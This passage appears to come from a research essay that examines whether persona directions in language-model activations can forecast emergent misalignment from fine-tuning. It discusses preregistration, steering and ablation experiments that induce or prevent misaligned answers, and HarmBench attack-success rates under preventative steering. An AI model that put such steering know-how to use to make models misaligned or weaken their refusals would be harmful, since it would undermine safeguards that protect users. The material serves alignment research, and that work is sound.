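Nadaf cites no registry entry or dated file with either the "pre-registered" claim or the thresholds, so readers have only the author's word that the thresholds were set before the results. That is no reason to doubt it, but it makes the claim weaker than "pre-registered" normally implies. So neither Nadaf nor Drake and Eberstadt provide a preregistered test of whether a persona direction forecasts the effect of new training data, and no other persona study discussed so far is known to have registered one.

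### Two registrations with published outcomes

Two studies of related questions show how such a test might work. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked whether language models can predict their own behaviour, such as how often they will abandon a correct answer when a user objects. They compared 15 prediction methods on nine sets of behavioural tests, using 12 model configurations from six developers.

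They first divided the test conditions into a development set and a frozen test set, and used the development set to choose the settings for each method. Then they wrote down every headline claim, with its direction, a numerical limit, and the text they would publish if it failed. They scored the frozen set only after that, and only once.

Of 13 registered outcomes, nine held as stated, one held partly and three did not. One failure involved a method that invented new scenarios, measured the model's behaviour in them, and used the results to predict its behaviour in the real tests. On the development set, showing the scenario writer the real test questions raised the correlation by 0.22. This would have looked like a finding without the second stage, where the change on the frozen set was −0.01, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.09.

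Another failure concerned whether a model's predictions fitted its own behaviour better than other models' behaviour. In the development data, this advantage was concentrated in two of the nine test sets, where it was 0.21 and 0.17. On the frozen set, it was −0.11 and 0.03. For the third, Blandfort and Pawar hoped to show that frontier models were at most 0.05 better than smaller ones at describing themselves. The estimate was 0.02, but the interval reached 0.17, so they reported finding no improvement and did not claim to have ruled one out.

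Some limits were easy to meet, so the score of nine out of 13 doesn't measure how reliable the study is. For example, the researchers predicted that models' plain descriptions of themselves would correlate with behaviour at no more than 0.17, and the result was 0.03. The registration is a file in the study's own code repository. Owners can rewrite a repository's history, so an outside registry would give better evidence of the registration date.

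The second study is about automated interpretability, in which one language model describes what a feature inside another model responds to and a third scores the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Xupeng Chen (2026) tested a rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle word of the example was marked. The rule's accuracy, averaged over positive and negative examples, was 97.9%, compared with 83.8% for the language models that had read the description. Chen had to reconstruct which words were marked, but a rule that only counted the marks and depended less on that reconstruction still reached 96.9%.

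Chen then tested whether this flaw changes which features score best, using a decision rule written beforehand. Across 49 features, scores on the flawed data had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the shortcut and 0.73 with scores on cleaner data. The rule compared these two correlations, and the registered verdict was that the shortcut had not been shown to harm the ranking. Chen also ran the rule on artificial rankings, where it first reported harm when the shortcut made up about 60% of the mixture. The rule could therefore have missed a smaller distortion, and a persona study should also check how large an effect its failure threshold can detect.

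The paper lists the registered rules and their outcomes, the departures from the plan, and the analyses that Chen added later. The registration file is due to appear with the code, so readers can't check the file's date from the paper alone.

### Objections to registering

Fine-tuning a small model takes little compute, so a forecast is easy to test again on new data. Independent reruns are excellent evidence, but a team that reruns its own forecast privately can publish only the successes. If it tests a worthless forecast on 20 new sets of models, it has a 64% chance of at least one significant success at the 5% level.

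Registration is also less convincing when experiments can be rerun quickly. A drug trial takes years, so a record filed at the start was almost certainly made before the results existed. But a team studying persona shifts could fine-tune its models one day and register its forecast the next. To prevent this, the team can make the test depend on something it doesn't yet have. For example, it could commit to drawing its datasets from a large public collection using a random number that someone else will publish a week later. Or another group could write the datasets and fine-tune the models after the first group has published its direction and the rule for computing the forecast.

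Exploratory researchers can still follow up surprises after registering a study. Chen noticed only after registering that a rule based solely on the order of the examples scored 0.227 on a well-known benchmark, while GPT-4 scored 0.160. Chen published the finding and labelled it as unplanned, so readers can treat it as a lead to test on new data.

A registration can also commit researchers to a bad test. Chen trained a small model on the flawed data and registered a criterion for whether it had learned the shortcut. The model had to keep at least half its score when given a blank description. It kept 12%, so it didn't meet the criterion. But the test was misleading because the model had never seen a blank description in training. A copy trained without descriptions reached 83% of the full model's score, so most of the score was available without reading them. Chen reported both results and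 kept the registered verdict. A team that discovers a flaw in its plan can do the same, as long as it doesn't present the better test as the original one.

Some teams will want to run a pilot first, because they need to know how much persona shifts vary before they can choose a sensible threshold for failure. This is fine if they exclude the pilot cases from the result. Chen compared a new scoring model with GPT-4 on 40 neurons, found no clear difference, and then fixed the main test before extending the comparison to 400 neurons, including the original 40. The new model scored higher on 256 of the 400. It still scored higher on 232 of the 360 neurons outside the pilot, so the result didn't depend on the pilot. A persona team could similarly explore on eight datasets and then register its forecast for 32 others.

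### Circularity that registration doesn't remove

Registration prevents a team from quietly changing its direction or its test after seeing the results, but it does not remove a dependence that the team built into the plan. A team could register the earlier study of eight datasets, predict a correlation above 0.9 and probably succeed, and the direction would still add nothing to what the team could learn by reading the files. If the team uses the same judge for both the direction and the scores, any bias in that judge will help the forecast as much with registration as without it.

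Published results can also make a registered forecast a weaker test than it appears. Any team that chooses the insecure code and bad medical advice datasets in 2026 already knows roughly how they affect several models, and can pick a direction that ranks them correctly before registering the forecast. The known results would then have influenced the predictor, even if the forecast was recorded honestly and dated correctly. Only datasets whose effects nobody has yet measured avoid this problem.

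## Whether steering experiments answer the objection

Defenders of persona directions can answer the circularity objection with steering experiments, whose results don't depend on when anyone wrote down a forecast. Post-hoc searching can produce a correlation more easily than it can produce a successful intervention. Suppose that adding a direction to a model that nobody has fine-tuned makes the model misaligned, and that removing the direction during fine-tuning on harmful data prevents the misalignment. A direction that was only an artefact of selection should produce neither effect.

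Steering experiments answer the objection well for the search described earlier, in which a team keeps the best of 196 unrelated directions. A direction that won by luck is effectively random, and steering with random directions at moderate strength has very little effect. Steering experiments are a weaker answer if the search itself used steering. Wang and colleagues steered with 1,000 features and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly, so the strength of those ten was also subject to selection.

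### Causing, carrying and forecasting

The defence combines three claims: that the direction can cause the behaviour, that fine-tuning works through the direction, and that the direction's value before training predicts the persona shift. The first can be true even if the other two are false. Pressing a car's accelerator makes the car go faster, but a car can also speed up by rolling downhill, and nobody can predict how hard the driver will press the pedal tomorrow just from knowing that it works.

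| Experiment | Claim it tests |
|---|---|
| Add the direction to the original model while it writes | The direction can cause the behaviour |
| Remove the direction from a model that is already misaligned | The trained model expresses the behaviour through the direction |
| Remove the direction, or push against it, throughout fine-tuning | Fine-tuning works through the direction |
| Score many datasets, then fine-tune on each | The value before training predicts the shift |

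Only the last experiment tests a forecast, and it involves no steering.

### Adding the direction

Nadaf has the cleanest evidence that a direction can cause misalignment, because the persona subspace came from the original model before any fine-tuning on harmful data. At layers 18, 24 and 30, Nadaf adds a multiple of the subspace's leading direction $\hat u_\ell$ to the activation $h$ of every token:

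$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, s_\ell\, \hat u_\ell$$

Here $s_\ell$ is the typical length of an activation at layer $\ell$, so $\alpha = 0.3$ means a push equal to 30% of that length. At $\alpha = 0.1$, no answers were misaligned. The rate rose to 5.6% at 0.2 and 45.4% at 0.3, and 98% of answers at 0.3 were still coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any of these strengths. Fine-tuning the same model on risky financial advice produced 27.7% misaligned answers on the same questions.

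The steering result leaves little doubt that the direction can cause what the judge scores as misalignment in this model. It doesn't show that fine-tuning moves the model nearly as far along that direction as steering does.

Drake and Eberstadt took a persona direction from one 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and added it to another that shared only its pretraining. Across three training seeds, this made 2.83% of answers misaligned, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. With 800 answers per condition, that is about 23 misaligned answers against nine. A larger run with 2,000 answers gave 3.55%, against 0.90% for a random direction and 0.55% with nothing added. They also tried a sentiment direction, scaled to the same length, which gave 0.38%.

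The effect is small but specific to the persona direction. Since that direction came from the answers of models that were already misaligned, the transplant also supports part of the defence, namely that a direction found after the fact can still be a real cause. But the effect depends on the model that receives the direction. In another of the researchers' tests, adding the direction made a base model misaligned, while both instruction-tuned models resisted. This doesn't fit well with their statement elsewhere that steering mainly damages the base model's coherence.

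Steering is also a poor way to choose between candidate directions, because quite different directions can pass the test. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted directions for four traits from checkpoints throughout the pretraining of the open model OLMo-3-7B. The earliest directions, extracted after 0.22% of pretraining, still steered the finished, instruction-tuned model, although their cosine with the directions from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. If activations varied equally in all dimensions, projections onto two directions with a cosine of 0.3 would correlate at 0.3. Two directions could therefore both steer a model towards evil but rank eight training datasets quite differently. Later directions did tend to steer more strongly, so steering strength gives some basis for choosing between them.

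### Removing the direction

To test whether fine-tuning works through the persona subspace, Nadaf removed it during training. If the columns of $Q_\ell$ are the subspace's directions at layer $\ell$ (at most four), the operation is

$$h \leftarrow h - Q_\ell Q_\ell^\top h$$

for every token and every training step. Nadaf then switched the removal off before testing, so the test measured what the weights had learned without the subspace. Misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0% over 2,100 answers from three training seeds. Removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. The rate was also 0.0% after training on reckless sports advice, and stayed at about zero through a second pass over the financial data.

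The removal also eliminated the behaviour that the training data taught directly. The rate of bad financial advice fell from 90.2% of scored answers to financial questions to zero, although Nadaf's plan had allowed a loss of only five percentage points. The average alignment score on the broader questions rose from 34 to about 93, close to the original model's score of about 95 even with a weak random push. On these measures, the model looks much like one that was never trained on the bad advice.

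If the removal simply stopped the model from learning the bad financial advice, there was nothing to spread to other subjects, which is a less interesting result than blocking the path from that advice to general misalignment. Nadaf acknowledges that the removal may have left the model unable to represent a bad character at all. Nadaf also points out that the same alignment score measures both the narrow and the broad behaviour, so the collapse in bad financial advice isn't independent evidence of what the removal did.

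Drake and Eberstadt come closer to separating the two. They removed their persona direction while training a model on insecure code with LoRA. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0% were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction instead. The model still wrote insecure code at nearly the same rate (8.0% of its coherent code, compared with 10.4%). One would expect these results if part of the spread from insecure code to broad misalignment goes through the direction. However, they trained only one model per condition and had taken the direction from misaligned models' answers.

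Removing the direction after training has a weaker effect. Nadaf reduced misalignment in an already misaligned model from 27.9% to 17.7% this way. The remaining misalignment may come through other routes, or removal may be less effective at that stage. Drake and Eberstadt reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8% in a model trained on bad medical advice, using a direction from that model's own answers. The persona direction from insecure code had no such effect on that model. This is a problem for forecasting, because a forecaster would have had two plausible misalignment directions and needed the fine-tuned model's answers to find the one that mattered.

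One of Nadaf's results also counts against the simplest account of fine-tuning, in which training just adds a fixed multiple of the persona direction to the activations. Nadaf filtered the gradient so that the matrices writing into the residual stream couldn't change along the subspace. If the simplest account were right, the filter should have greatly reduced misalignment, but misalignment was 26.6% with the filter and 26.7% without it. The existing weights can still write along the subspace if training changes their input, so fine-tuning may change the activations along it indirectly.

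### Pushing away from the direction during training

Drake and Eberstadt got the opposite result when they pushed against a persona direction instead of deleting it. They fully fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice, subtracted a multiple of the direction from its activations throughout training, and stopped subtracting at test time. Misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average, and by at least 23 percentage points in each of three training seeds. Pushing along random directions gave misalignment rates of 15.5% to 19.4%, at or below the rate without a push.

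Their explanation is that the optimiser compensates. A simple model makes this concrete. Let $t$ be the shift along the direction that would best fit the training data, $c$ the researchers' push, and $s$ the shift that the weights learn. If training compensates for a fraction $\kappa$ of the push, then

$$s = t - \kappa c$$

At test time the push is gone and only $s$, the shift the weights learned, remains. A push away from misalignment during training makes $c$ negative, so the weights learn a larger shift than they otherwise would. A push towards misalignment makes $s$ smaller. Researchers use this as "preventative steering", which Drake and Eberstadt attribute to Runjin Chen and colleagues. Adding a trait's direction during training removes the pressure on the weights to learn the trait.

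Deleting the subspace prevents this kind of compensation, because anything the weights add along it at those layers disappears before it can affect the loss. That may be why deletion prevented misalignment in Nadaf's experiment, while pushing increased it in Drake and Eberstadt's. The two experiments also differ in model size, training data and fine-tuning method, so the choice between deleting and pushing may not fully explain the different results.

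The reversal matters for any forecast that relies on the sign of a projection. At the steered layer, the push lowers the raw projection of every training response by the same amount, so a forecaster using raw projections would wrongly predict less misalignment. The projection difference should do better, because the push lowers the projections of the training response and the model's own response equally, leaving the difference between them unchanged. If the push also makes the model's own answers milder, the difference grows. Drake and Eberstadt report neither score for the steered runs, so this is a deduction. The reversal doesn't refute the claim that data with a higher projection difference cause a larger shift.

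It does show how easily a causal account can explain either a rise or a fall in misalignment. If pushing away from the direction had lowered misalignment, that would have counted as evidence that fine-tuning works through the persona. Misalignment rose, and Drake and Eberstadt reasonably take that as evidence for the same conclusion, since random pushes didn't raise it. They also pushed a model towards the direction while training it on insecure code, and found no more misalignment than with a random push. The equation can fit that result too, if $t$ is near zero. To forecast anything, the researchers would have to commit to a sign beforehand.

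### A direction can change more than its trait

Even a large and reliable steering effect doesn't show that the direction represents the trait in its name. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked what else preventative steering changes. They extracted directions for sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts) by the usual method. For each trait, they fine-tuned three open models on data showing the trait while adding its direction, then tested the models without the added direction.

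The hallucination direction had a bigger effect on safety than on hallucination. One measure of safety was the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | Attack success, no steering | Attack success, strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The hallucination score stayed at 70% or above in all three models. Most of the safety change came at steering strengths where that score was still above 96%. A team that measured only harmful compliance could have concluded that it had found a direction for harmfulness.

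Sycophancy steering had smaller effects, and they differed between safety tests. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, attack success on HarmBench started and ended at 48%, while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

Tang and colleagues suggest that the hallucination direction may partly counteract damage from the hallucination data, which seemed to weaken the models' refusals before any steering. They ran each condition once, reported no confidence intervals, and didn't compare the persona directions with random ones. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, steering along random directions during training lowered misalignment by several points, so some of the change in refusals might have happened with any direction, though falls of 39 to 85 points are much harder to explain that way.

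### What a matched control excludes

A random control rules out the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. What else it rules out depends on which properties of the steering vector the researchers matched in the control.

Nadaf compared removing the four-dimensional persona subspace with removing four random directions in the same way at the same layers. The random directions contain on average only 0.08% of an activation's squared length, so removing them deletes almost nothing. The persona subspace contains much more, so the comparison doesn't show whether removing any other subspace with a similarly large share would also have prevented the misalignment. Nadaf acknowledges this but didn't run the control that would test it.

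A fairer control would draw directions from the activations themselves. Let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix, and multiply a random normal vector by $\Sigma^{1/2}$. The resulting direction holds, on average, roughly this share of the variance:

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}$$

If the activations vary mostly within 50 dimensions, a random direction drawn from those dimensions accounts for about 2% of the variance, compared with 0.02% for an ordinary random direction. The team could keep only the draws that account for the same share of variance as the persona direction.

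The number of random draws also matters. Nadaf used one random subspace for all three training seeds. If the persona subspace has a larger effect than every one of $n$ random subspaces, ranking alone gives a p-value of $1/(n+1)$, which is one half for a single draw and reaches 5% only with 19. This p-value understates how informative one draw is, because random subspaces in so many dimensions all contain about equally little of any given direction. Drake and Eberstadt drew a new random direction for each seed when they pushed against the persona during training.

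Moskvoretskii and colleagues checked their steering effects against random and shuffled controls. In general, a shuffled control mixes up which responses count as showing the trait before computing the direction. The shuffled direction still comes from real activations, so it is more likely than a random vector to lie in dimensions that the model uses. If the true direction steers the model and the shuffled one doesn't, the effect must depend on some difference between the responses that show the trait and those that don't. But shuffling removes every systematic difference between them, including tone and length as well as the trait, so this control can't identify which one caused the effect.

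None of these controls deals with a biased judge. If the judge scores theatrical answers as evil, as in the earlier example, a direction that represents only theatricality would pass every test in the defence. Even Nadaf, whose extraction needs no judge, uses one to score the steered answers. A more direct test than a random control would be to steer along a harmless theatrical direction and check whether the evil score rises. Drake and Eberstadt's sentiment direction was a step towards this, although it tests for a different kind of bias.

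### From a cause to a forecast

Suppose that none of these problems applies, and that the direction really does cause misalignment. It could still forecast badly. Write $s$ for how far fine-tuning moves the model along the direction. If projection difference is related to the persona shift only through $s$, and both relations are linear, then

$$\mathrm{corr}(\Delta p,\ \text{shift}) = \mathrm{corr}(\Delta p,\ s)\times\mathrm{corr}(s,\ \text{shift})$$

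Steering experiments give a reason to expect the second correlation on the right to be high, but they provide no information about the first, which depends on how training on the data moves the model. If the second is 0.9 and the first is 0.2, the correlation between forecast and outcome is only 0.18.

Drake and Eberstadt's comparison of training methods shows that the first link, from projection difference to activation change, does not always hold. The projection difference for insecure code does not depend on the training method. Yet the change in the model's activations had a cosine of +0.17 with the persona direction after the lowest-rank LoRA training and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. Misalignment was 10.4% after the LoRA training and close to zero after full fine-tuning. No score that ignores the training method can predict both results. The projection difference could still be useful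 to a team that always trains the same way and only needs to rank datasets, but neither Drake and Eberstadt nor Nadaf tests whether a persona direction's projection difference can rank them.

The steering results therefore rule out one version of the circularity objection, at least for Nadaf's subspace, which is that it is a meaningless direction that happened to match some fine-tuned models. They barely weaken the objection to the forecast itself. In the earlier example of eight datasets, even a direction that causes evil behaviour could add nothing to the forecast.
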